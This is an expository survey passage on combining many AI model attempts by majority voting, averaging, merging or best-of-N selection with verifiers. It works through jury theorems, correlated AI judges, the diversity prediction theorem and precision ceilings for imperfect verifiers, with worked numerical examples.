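# Voting over many AI attempts or picking the best one in automated research

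## Voting over many AI attempts and picking the best one

A language model usually gives a different output each time it runs on the same problem, because it picks each word partly at random. Researchers can therefore run the model many times and turn the outputs into one result. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 outputs per question for arithmetic and common-sense questions in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*.

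A system can turn many outputs into one in two broad ways. It can aggregate them, by counting votes, taking an average or having a model write a new result from the old ones. Or it can pick one output and discard the rest, which requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. The main question in what follows is how reliable that method must be for picking to be the better choice.

An *attempt* is one complete output of an AI system for a given problem, such as an answer, proof, program, method or idea. The *generator* is the model or agent that produces the attempts. The *verifier* judges them, and can be software, another model or a person.

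*Coverage*, also called pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct. If each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2 and 20 attempts, coverage is about 99%. In practice p is unknown, so Brown and colleagues estimate coverage from a large pool of attempts by calculating how often a random draw of N would contain a correct one. If 4 attempts in a pool of 20 are correct, a random draw of 5 contains at least one of them 72% of the time. A perfect verifier's success rate would equal coverage, and no method that has to return one of the existing attempts can do better.

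A *majority vote* returns the answer that most attempts agree on. Strictly, this is a plurality, since the winner may have far less than half the votes. Wang and colleagues named the method self-consistency. They had the model write out its reasoning before each answer, then counted only the final answers. They hypothesized that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* that a vote ignores whether the reasoning behind an answer is valid. *Averaging* is the counterpart for quantities on a scale. It returns the mean or median of the estimates, which may differ from every individual estimate.

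*Best-of-N* means drawing N attempts and using a verifier to choose which one to return. Some verifiers score each attempt, and the system returns the top scorer. Others only accept or reject. For these, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the simplest rule, which is to return a random accepted attempt and count the problem as failed if the verifier accepts none. Such a verifier has a *true acceptance rate*, the share of correct attempts it accepts, and a *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong attempts it accepts. For a perfect verifier, these are 100% and 0%. A weighted vote combines voting with verification by counting each attempt's vote in proportion to its score.

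*Merging* has a model read several attempts and write one new result from them. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with a prompt saying that any, all or none of the attempts may be correct, and instructing the model to fix mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. Merging can therefore succeed when every attempt is wrong, which voting and picking cannot do. But a right answer from merging is hard to interpret, because the model may have reached it in any of the three ways listed in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026): copying a correct attempt, combining sound steps from flawed ones, or solving the problem again. To tell whether reading the attempts helped, researchers must compare merging with the same model working from the problem alone.

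### An example with 20 attempts

Suppose a generator makes 20 attempts at a problem with a short answer. Nine attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. Voting picks the common wrong answer. A perfect verifier accepts only the four right attempts, so best-of-N returns the right answer.

A leaky verifier might accept every right attempt and also a quarter of the wrong ones. On average it would then accept four right attempts and four wrong ones, so a random pick among those would be right about half the time. That is better than voting, which has no chance of picking a right answer here, and better than picking one attempt at random from all of them, which is right one time in five.

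If the right answer instead has nine attempts and the common wrong answer has four, with seven scattered wrong answers as before, the vote succeeds. The leaky verifier accepts the nine right attempts and, on average, 2.75 of the 11 wrong ones, so the pick is right about three times in four. The verifier is now less reliable than the vote, although it was more reliable in the previous case and its error rates have not changed. The user cannot tell the two cases apart from the tally, because both show one answer with nine attempts, another with four, and seven scattered answers.

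Choosing an answer other than the vote's can help or hurt, so Agrawal and colleagues count *fixes* (the vote was wrong and the pick is right) separately from *breaks* (the vote was right and the pick is wrong). Compared with voting, picking can gain at most the share of problems on which the vote is wrong but some attempt is right, and it can lose at most the share on which the vote is right but the attempts disagree.

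The arithmetic above treats the verifier's mistakes as independent, but nine copies of one wrong answer look much alike, and a verifier that accepts one of them will probably accept all nine. Suppose the leaky verifier accepts all nine a quarter of the time and otherwise rejects all nine. The pick is right about 72% of the time when it rejects them and about 27% when it accepts them. The average, 61%, is somewhat higher than under independence, but success now depends largely on a single judgment. Two error rates therefore do not describe a verifier completely, because it also matters which mistakes occur together.

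### Outputs that allow a vote

Voting requires a way to tell whether two attempts give the same answer. Numbers, multiple-choice letters and yes-or-no answers can be compared directly, and Wang and colleagues limited their method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set. Even then, the same answer can be written in different ways. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, which are equal but split the vote unless a symbolic checker matches them first.

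Two programs for the same task can behave identically even though their code rarely matches line by line. The usual procedure, described by Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, is to run all the programs on the same inputs, group those with identical outputs, and return a program from the largest group. If the task comes with too few inputs to tell the programs apart, more are needed, and in *Semantic Voting* (2026) a language model writes them. Programs in the same group may still differ on untested inputs.

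Proofs, methods and ideas are harder to vote on. Two valid proofs of a theorem can have no step in common, and if the attempts vote only on whether a conjecture is true, the researcher still has no proof. One response is to loosen the notion of agreement. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) looks for agreement in the numerical representations that models compute from text, where passages with similar meaning lie close together. Chen and colleagues instead give all the attempts to a model and ask it to pick the most consistent one. In one of their examples, each attempt gives a different list of names, and the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others. They argue that consistency is easier to assess than quality. However, consistency may be the wrong criterion for research, since the most typical of a hundred ideas is often not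 the one a researcher is looking for.

For outputs like these, aggregation mostly means either merging the attempts or voting on verdicts. In voting on verdicts, several judges read each attempt and accept or reject it, and the majority decides. This differs from a majority vote over attempts because the votes come from the judges. The panel of judges is a verifier, with a true and a false acceptance rate like any other, so a system that uses it to choose an attempt is picking.

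### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in how much a fixed rule determines the verdict. The list below runs from the strictest rule to the loosest, but a stricter rule is not necessarily more accurate.

A *proof checker* is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and confirms that every step follows. The most widely used is Lean, which dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Mathematicians first have to formalize a proof, which means rewriting it as code. Lean then establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but not that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). For instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's whole numbers, so a statement that ignores this can mean something unintended without any warning from Lean. *A correspondence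 problem for mathematical proof* (2026) describes an early formal proof of a famous theorem about prime numbers in which no number met the definition of "prime", so the theorem applied to nothing.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examined the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 of which came with Lean code. It reports that in around 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not promised that it would. Models do not reliably notice such gaps. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory, three wrong statements survived several rounds of checking by the AI until a human constructed counterexamples.

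The checker can also have bugs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three apparent proofs by a 2025 model to a fault in older versions of Lean. The checker also can't confirm a correct proof written in ordinary mathematical prose until someone formalizes it, which used to take years for a long proof. Anthropic reports that its model Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formal proof is 13 million lines long, and Xena's author could compile it only after borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores.

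*Tests* run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They miss any fault that the chosen inputs do not trigger. They also reject some correct programs. When Brown and colleagues ran a programming-contest dataset's tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, some of the solutions failed for 35 of 122 problems. Some of these problems allowed several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one. In a second dataset, of real software faults, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another.

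A *measured score on held-out data* can be used when each attempt is a method, such as a way to train a model or predict a quantity. The researcher runs the method on data not used to develop it and records a number. An *outcome-gradable problem* is a research problem on which a fixed score of this kind can measure success. A method can score well and still be poor in ways the score does not measure. The score is also noisy, and the noise does more harm when more attempts compete. If 100 methods are all truly 80% accurate, and each is tested on 1,000 examples with independent errors, the best will score about 83% because of luck.

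*Trained scoring models*, also called reward models, learn from examples of good and bad attempts to score new ones. Some score only the finished attempt, and others score every step. Bay and Yearick (2026) stress in *When More Sampling Hurts* that such a model, like a finite set of tests, scores a proxy for the truth, and that a wrong answer can still pass. These models are weak at scoring attempts that resemble the good examples in form but not in substance.

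An *AI judge* is a general language model instructed to assess attempts. It needs no special training and can read anything, including research ideas. Chen and colleagues note from earlier work that it may favour an attempt because of its place in the list. If the same model generates and judges the attempts, the weakness that caused an error can also lead it to approve the error, which is why Agrawal and colleagues distinguish a model that checks its own attempts from a separate and stronger checker. Adding judges helps less than one might expect. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

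A *human expert* follows no fixed rule, so they can ask whether a statement, test or score was the right one to begin with. A human caught the three wrong statements in *AI4SLT*. But experts are slow, and they can be unsure even of their own work. Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to check. De Moura, who created Lean, quotes the mathematician Peter Scholze, who spent much of 2019 on a proof and still had "some small lingering doubts" about it. A team later verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections.

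### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory gives exact answers for any number of attempts if its assumptions hold. Bay and Yearick derive limits on voting by assuming that attempts at a problem are interchangeable and that answers are marked accurately. Iyengar's formula for picking the best attempt allows for verifier errors, but assumes that the attempts and their verdicts are independent for a given problem. Only measurement can show whether real generators and verifiers meet these assumptions.

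Human innovation contests have open problems, real prizes and judges who want a usable result. But the contestants are separate people with different training, and they may work less hard when they have more rivals. Twenty attempts by one AI model all come from the same training, and rivalry doesn't reduce the effort behind them. Studies of these contests are therefore better evidence about how the best of many entries compares with the average than about how many attempts an AI system should make.

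In a controlled experiment on problems with known answers, a researcher can count every error and change only the selection method. Agrawal and colleagues draw four attempts per problem once and give the same four to every method, so no method benefits from a luckier draw. Such experiments have a narrow setting, however. Farmanfarmaian tested one small model on two competitions of 30 problems each, and sorted the sets of attempts by how many were correct, which a user facing an open problem cannot do.

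Case reports describe systems used on problems that were open at the time. They seldom include the results a different selection method would have produced from the same attempts, and they often omit failures. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results at a stated cost of less than $2,000 each, the software developer Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that sum on without finding a solution. For some problems in First Proof, a mathematics challenge for AI systems, OpenAI had people choose the best of a few attempts to submit, and it conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

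## The theory of voting and averaging

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of voting over attempts comes from the study of juries. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet argued that a group can be right far more often than any of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem in modern form. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that one voter's success or failure does not change the odds for any other. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. (Group sizes must be odd, so that there are no ties.)

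Suppose three voters are each independently right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each voter is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. List and Goodin (2001) calculated in *Epistemic Democracy* that with voters who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, even 1,001 voters reach only 74%.

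The theorem follows from the law of large numbers. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the right answer with probability p, so the share of right votes settles near p as votes are added. The majority of a large group is therefore almost certainly right if p is above one half. If p is below one half, the majority is almost certainly wrong, and a single voter does better than the group.

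These percentages apply before the votes are counted. With 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of cases, but that falls to 84.5% after a split of 8 to 6, according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). For a fixed p, the probability that the majority is right after the count depends only on the margin d, and equals 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). A vote of 501 to 499 is therefore no better evidence than two attempts that agree. In practice p is uncertain, and such a close vote would suggest that p is nearer to one half than the user had thought.

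### More than two answers

Most problems have more than two possible answers, and a generator may give the right one less than half the time. List and Goodin proved that voting can still work as long as the right answer is more likely than each individual wrong answer. The right answer is then the most likely to win, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as voters are added.

Their proof that the right answer is the most likely winner works by swapping votes. If a particular wrong answer wins a tally, exchanging its votes with those of the right answer gives a new tally that the right answer wins. The new tally is more probable because it has more votes for the answer that voters are more likely to choose. Every tally that the wrong answer wins can be paired in this way with a more probable one that the right answer wins, so the right answer must win more often.

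The number of voters needed depends on how much more likely each voter is to choose the right answer than the most common wrong one. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer and 35% and 25% chances of choosing two wrong ones, the right answer wins 41% of the time with 11 voters, about 60% with 51 and 96.5% with 1,001. If the right answer has a 35% chance but four wrong ones have 20%, 15%, 15% and 15%, it wins 97% of the time with 101 voters. The right answer's expected lead in votes grows in proportion to the number of voters, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so halving a small lead in probability roughly quadruples the number of voters needed.

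Bay and Yearick suggest a simpler way to choose the number of attempts. They calculate an effective number of answers, 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities, and recommend stopping at around that number or a small multiple of it. This is reasonable when one answer is clearly the most likely. For the 40–35–25 split, however, the effective number is 2.9, and even with 11 attempts the vote is hardly better than a single attempt.

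### The modal ceiling

Bay and Yearick derive a limit on voting, the *modal ceiling*, named after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. Suppose that on a given problem the generator produces each possible answer with a fixed probability, independently each time. As attempts accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so if one answer is more likely than all the others, it eventually takes the lead and keeps it. The vote therefore ends up right on all the problems where the generator's most common answer is right, and only on those. Over a whole set of problems, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of problems where the most common answer is right, which does not depend on the number of attempts.

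On a problem where the most common answer is wrong, extra attempts make the vote less likely to be right. If the 40% answer in the earlier 40–35–25 split is wrong and the 35% answer is right, a single attempt is right 35% of the time. With 1,001 attempts, the 40% answer wins 96.5% of the time, so the vote is right at most 3.5% of the time. Coverage, which is also a perfect verifier's success rate, is already 99% at 11 attempts and keeps rising towards 100%.

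On a mixed set of problems, the accuracy of voting can rise and then fall as the number of attempts grows. The table below combines List and Goodin's figures for two options. Each attempt is right 60% of the time on half of the problems and 49% of the time on the other half.

| Attempts | Vote right, easier half | Vote right, harder half | Vote right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49% | 55% |
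| 11 | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| 101 | 98% | 42% | 70% |
| 301 | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| 1,001 | 100% | 26% | 63% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In the limit of many attempts, voting does worse here than a single attempt. The name "ceiling" is slightly misleading because a vote over a moderate number of attempts can do better than the limit. A user who stopped at 101 attempts would see only an improvement over a single attempt.

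Jury theorists had already found a version of this limit for two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem in which all voters face the same circumstances, such as an honest or a lying witness. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. It rises steadily to this limit if the voters' accuracy is at least as likely to be above one half by any given amount as below it by the same amount. The example in the table does not meet this condition, because accuracy is 49% half the time and never 51%.

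When there are many possible answers, the limit can be much higher than the two-option version implies, because wrong answers split the remaining votes. In one set of logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, a small model gave the right answer more than half the time on 20% of problems, but its most common answer was right on 45%.

More attempts by the same generator do not raise the modal ceiling, but adding a different generator can. Suppose model A gives the right answer 40% of the time and wrong answer X 50% of the time, while model B gives the right answer 40% of the time and a different wrong answer, Y, 50% of the time. Voting over many attempts from either model alone picks the wrong answer, but in an equal mixture the right answer gets 40% of the votes and X and Y get 25% each, so the right answer wins. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025), which uses "best-of" to mean majority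 voting, reports two models whose majority-vote accuracy on a mathematics competition, in the limit of many attempts, was 90.0% and 73.0% separately and 93.3% together. In that limit, a mixture solves every problem that both models solve, because an answer that leads in both also leads in the mixture, but it can fail on problems that only one of them solves.

### Correlated voters

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent voters, but voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence, methods or training. Let r be the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the voters are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. A standard formula from survey statistics converts r into an *effective number of voters*.

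To derive it, record each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every voter is right with probability p, each record has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of records has covariance r × p(1 − p). With n voters there are n variances and, counting each pair in both orders, n(n − 1) covariances. Adding these and dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right votes:

p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

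If n voters are each right with probability p, and any two votes have correlation r, the share of right votes has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent voters the variance would be p(1 − p)/n, so the share varies as much as it would with n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters. This effective number of voters approaches 1/r as n grows. When r is 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

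*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for nine AI judges from seven model families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common verdict of 100 human readers. r averaged 0.39, so the nine judges counted for 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 voters. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would count for only about 2.6 voters.

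The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while a simulation with independent judges predicted about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it would be from nine independent voters. More elaborate weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between real and independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as the panel, at 71.8%, and beat it on two other datasets, though a user would need to know in advance which judge was best.

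Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from models reading ambiguous sentences the same way, which would matter less on problems with a definite answer. Kohli estimates that human disagreement accounts for only 7% of the gap, but this would not capture every systematic difference in how models and people read sentences.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also finds, from the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, that errors often fall on the same cases. It models this dependence to choose how many accepting votes a panel should require when a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection, or the reverse. A panel that judges research attempts could use such a threshold instead of a simple majority.

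The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it does not by itself determine how often the majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice from language models, proves that under one common model of shared influences, the majority accuracy of three voters falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p, the accuracy of a single voter, as the correlation r rises from 0 to 1. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared influences push the voters' accuracy below one half.

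Two committees can therefore have the same r and very different results. Suppose that in the first, shared circumstances make every voter either 60% or 90% accurate, with equal probability. In the second, they make every voter 82.5% accurate four times in five and 45% accurate one time in five. Average accuracy is 75% in both committees. Both also have an r of 0.12, so neither can count for more than about eight independent voters. But if both are very large, the majority is almost always right in the first and wrong one time in five in the second.

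The modal ceiling is a separate limit that applies even when attempts are independent. Suppose that on every problem a generator gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its attempts fail independently, so r is 0 and a thousand attempts count as a thousand. The vote still picks the wrong answer on almost every problem. In the 60-or-90 committee, by contrast, the voters are correlated but the majority approaches perfect accuracy.

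Repeated attempts by one model at the same problem are close to independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of a model on the same 500 problems and estimated the correlation within a problem at 0.0007. Pooling attempts across problems gave 0.40, because attempts tend to succeed together on easy problems and fail together on hard ones. The pooled figure matters for measuring a model's average accuracy, because at that correlation 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as much information as two or three single attempts at different problems. Whether the vote fails on a particular problem depends on which answer is most common there, not on the pooled correlation.

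### Averaging estimates

When the attempts are estimates of a quantity, an exact formula relates the error of their average to the errors of the individual estimates. It is known as the *diversity prediction theorem*:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the individuals − variance of the individuals

To prove it, let s be any one of the estimates, c their average and θ the true value. The error of an estimate splits into two parts, s − θ = (s − c) + (c − θ). Squaring gives

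(s − θ)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Averaging each term over all the estimates turns the left side into their mean squared error and the first term on the right into their variance. The middle term disappears because differences from an average sum to zero. The last term, the squared error of the average, is the same for every estimate, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Moving the variance to the other side gives the theorem.

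Suppose the estimates are 10, 20 and 60 and the truth is 25. The average is 30, so its squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, with a mean of 491.7. The squared distances from the average are 400, 100 and 900, with a mean of 466.7. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives 25, which equals the squared error of the average, consistent with the theorem.

Because variance is never negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual estimates, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. But the average does not always beat the best individual estimate. In the example, the estimate of 20 is as far from the truth as the average is. If the truth were 20, a perfect verifier would pick the correct estimate, while the average would be off by 10.

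The theorem comes from work on ensembles, which are groups of trained models whose outputs are combined. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for weighted averages of neural networks. They called the variance term "ambiguity" and pointed out that it can be calculated without knowing the truth. The mean squared error of the individual models is at least as large as this term. Strong disagreement therefore proves that the typical estimate is poor, but agreement does not prove that the estimates are good, since they may all be wrong in the same way.

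The social scientist Scott Page made this theorem widely known, along with another about diverse groups that search for a solution together. He illustrates the first with guesses of an ox's weight that the statistician Francis Galton analysed in 1907. The mean squared error of the guesses was 2,956.0 and their variance was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the average guess was only 0.6. The individual errors almost entirely cancelled out because the guesses fell on both sides of the true weight.

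Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, concludes that in collective prediction "diversity matters just as much as highly accurate models". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the formula. If every individual is accurate, the average must be accurate too, but no amount of variety ensures this. The theorem is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, and changing the estimates usually changes both terms on the right. If the 60 in the example is replaced with 90, the variance rises by 800, but the mean squared error of the individuals rises by 1,000, so the squared error of the average rises from 25 to 225. If the 60 is replaced with 45 instead, the average becomes exactly right even though the variance falls by more than half.

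Krogh and Vedelsby state that more ambiguity improves the ensemble, provided the individual errors do not increase. Their experiment shows that this can be hard to arrange. They trained five networks to reproduce a simple curve and withheld different examples from each. This was meant to make the networks more varied, but it also left each with less to learn from. Withholding 40 of the 200 examples gave about the same ensemble error as withholding none. In other set-ups the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

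The identity also applies only to squared error. The LessWrong post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* discusses how the advantage of averaging depends on the shape of the error function. If the true value is 20, the estimates are 10, 20 and 60, and only an estimate within 2 of the true value is useful, then picking an estimate at random succeeds a third of the time, while the average, 30, is always too far off.

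Averaging many attempts by one model has a limit much like the modal ceiling. If the model's estimates are independent, with variance v and a long-run average that differs from the truth by b, the expected squared error of the average of N estimates is b² + v/N. More attempts reduce only v/N, so the expected squared error cannot fall below b². *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee et al., 2026) asked three vision models to estimate weights and prices from photographs. Repeated estimates with more randomness gave no significant benefit, but combining different models did. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third too high, so their errors partly cancelled.

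Talebirad and colleagues explain that the mean, the median and the majority vote are closely related. The mean is the value with the smallest total squared distance from the attempts, the median has the smallest total distance, and the majority vote picks the answer that differs from the fewest attempts. Squaring gives extreme estimates a large influence on the mean. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) drew 30 estimates per question from each of ten older models, on questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. For every model, the median had a smaller error than both the mean and the most common answer. For one model, a few absurd estimates made the mean's error thousands of times larger than the median's.

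### What voting and averaging leave out

This theory covers numerical estimates and answers that can match each other, which leaves out most methods, proofs and ideas. It also assumes there is a right answer that does not depend on how the group decides.

Voting is particularly bad at selecting a rare good idea. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of containing one. Then 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one good idea. Even if all the good ideas were identical, they would get about five votes, while an ordinary idea that appears in a tenth of the attempts would get about 50. More attempts would only make the ordinary idea more certain to win. Voting works on arithmetic problems because it discards unusual answers, most of which are mistakes, but it also discards unusual discoveries.

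## The theory of picking the best attempt with an imperfect verifier

A verifier can find a good attempt that appears only once among hundreds, which a vote cannot do. How often it succeeds depends on how good the attempts are and on the verifier's mistakes. The simplest case is a verifier that makes no mistakes.

### A perfect verifier

When answers are either right or wrong, selection with a perfect verifier succeeds whenever at least one of the N attempts is right. The probability of this, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a single attempt is right. For small p, coverage reaches 95% after about 3/p attempts, which is about 60 if p is 0.05 and about 3,000 if p is 0.001.

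This formula applies to one problem at a time. Iyengar gives the example of a small model that solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

When quality lies on a scale, the theory uses the expected quality of the best attempt. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

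A short argument, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use for a related result, shows how slow this growth is. Let M be the largest of N draws X from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For any positive t, e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(tX) over all the draws, and the expected value of that sum is N × e^(t²σ²/2). Because e^(tE[M]) is at most the expected value of e^(tM), taking logarithms gives

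E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). The gain from picking is therefore proportional to the spread σ but grows only as √(ln N).

When only the best attempt counts, spread can matter more than the average. Suppose generator A produces attempts with a mean quality of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, while generator B has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. A single attempt from A is better by 10 points on average. The best of four attempts is about equally good from either generator, but the best of 100 averages 88 for B and only 73 for A. Researchers who study innovation contests also model each entry as a draw from a distribution.

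The benefit of making more attempts also depends on how their quality is distributed. Under an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal, the best of 1,000 attempts is 6.5 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.2. If a few research ideas are far better than the rest, making many attempts helps more than it would under a normal distribution, provided the verifier can recognize those few.

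### A verifier that accepts some wrong attempts

Suppose a verifier has a true acceptance rate τ and a false acceptance rate f. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. The verifier accepts it, correct or not, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar proves that if the system returns a random accepted attempt, the probability of success is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The bracketed factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. The factor a/s is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The two multiply because the attempts are independent, so the number of accepted attempts does not affect the chance that any one of them is correct. As N grows, the bracketed factor approaches 1 and the probability of success approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*.

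The table shows the results for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. The last column gives the false acceptance rate that would raise the ceiling to 90%.

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Coverage, 10 attempts | Success, 10 attempts | Coverage, 100 attempts | Success, 100 attempts | False acceptance rate for a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 86% | 100% | 89% | 4.3% |
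| 5% | 40% | 30% | 99% | 49% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 7% | 63% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.7% | 10% | 1.8% | 0.01% |

With 100 attempts, success already equals the ceiling in every row to the precision shown. In the bottom row, 1,000 attempts include, on average, one correct attempt and about 50 wrong ones that the verifier accepts. More attempts increase both numbers in the same proportion.

Expressed as the odds that an accepted attempt is correct, the ceiling is p/(1 − p) × τ/f, so the verifier multiplies the generator's odds by a fixed number, here 0.9/0.05 = 18. On a problem where correct attempts are ten times rarer, the false acceptance rate must be about ten times lower to give the same ceiling. Accepting more of the correct attempts helps much less. Even if the verifier accepted all of them, the ceiling in the bottom row would still be under 2%.

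A small trial can miss this problem. Iyengar shows that false acceptances reduce the success rate by at most N × f, so when N is much smaller than 1/f, a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong attempts performs almost as well as one that never does. If p is 5%, picking from five attempts succeeds 19% of the time with the verifier in the table and 21% with one that never accepts a wrong attempt. With 100 attempts, the figures are 49% and 99%.

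Picking a random accepted attempt gives the same success rate as checking attempts in order and stopping at the first one accepted, so generating more attempts after the first acceptance does not help. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate.

Adding checks can raise the ceiling. If two verifiers each multiply the odds by 18 and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to accept multiplies the odds by 324. The ceiling for a one-in-a-thousand problem then rises from 1.8% to about 25%. Three such verifiers would raise it to 85%.

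Repeated checks by similar judges can instead lower the ceiling. In an example of Iyengar's, 40% of attempts are correct. Of the wrong attempts, 60% are persuasive and fool the judge 75% of the time, while the rest fool it 5% of the time. The judge accepts the same 90% of correct attempts every time and always rejects the other 10%. A single verdict gives a ceiling of 56%, but a majority over many verdicts gives only 50%, because it accepts every persuasive wrong attempt and no additional correct ones. If the judge instead accepts each correct attempt 60% of the time, the majority accepts all of them and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. Extra verdicts raise the ceiling only if they lower the ratio of false to true acceptances.

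### Picking the top score

When the system picks the highest-scoring attempt instead, the winning score rises towards the top of the score range as the number of attempts grows. Iyengar proves that the success rate approaches the precision at the top of that range, which may be higher or lower than the average precision among accepted attempts.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same limit from the verifier's *ROC curve*, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the acceptance threshold moves from strict to lenient. At any threshold, the odds that an accepted attempt is correct are p/(1 − p) times the ratio of the true rate to the false rate. If both rates approach zero as the threshold becomes stricter, this ratio approaches the curve's slope at the origin. If that slope is k, the success rate of best-of-N approaches kp/(kp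 + 1 − p) as N grows.

Suppose p is 5%, and the verifier gives its maximum score to 10% of correct attempts and 0.1% of wrong ones. Then k is 100 and success approaches 84%. If the verifier instead gives its maximum score to 1% of both correct and wrong attempts, k is 1 and success approaches 5%, the same as a single attempt without a verifier. This can happen even if the verifier separates correct attempts from wrong ones well at lower scores.

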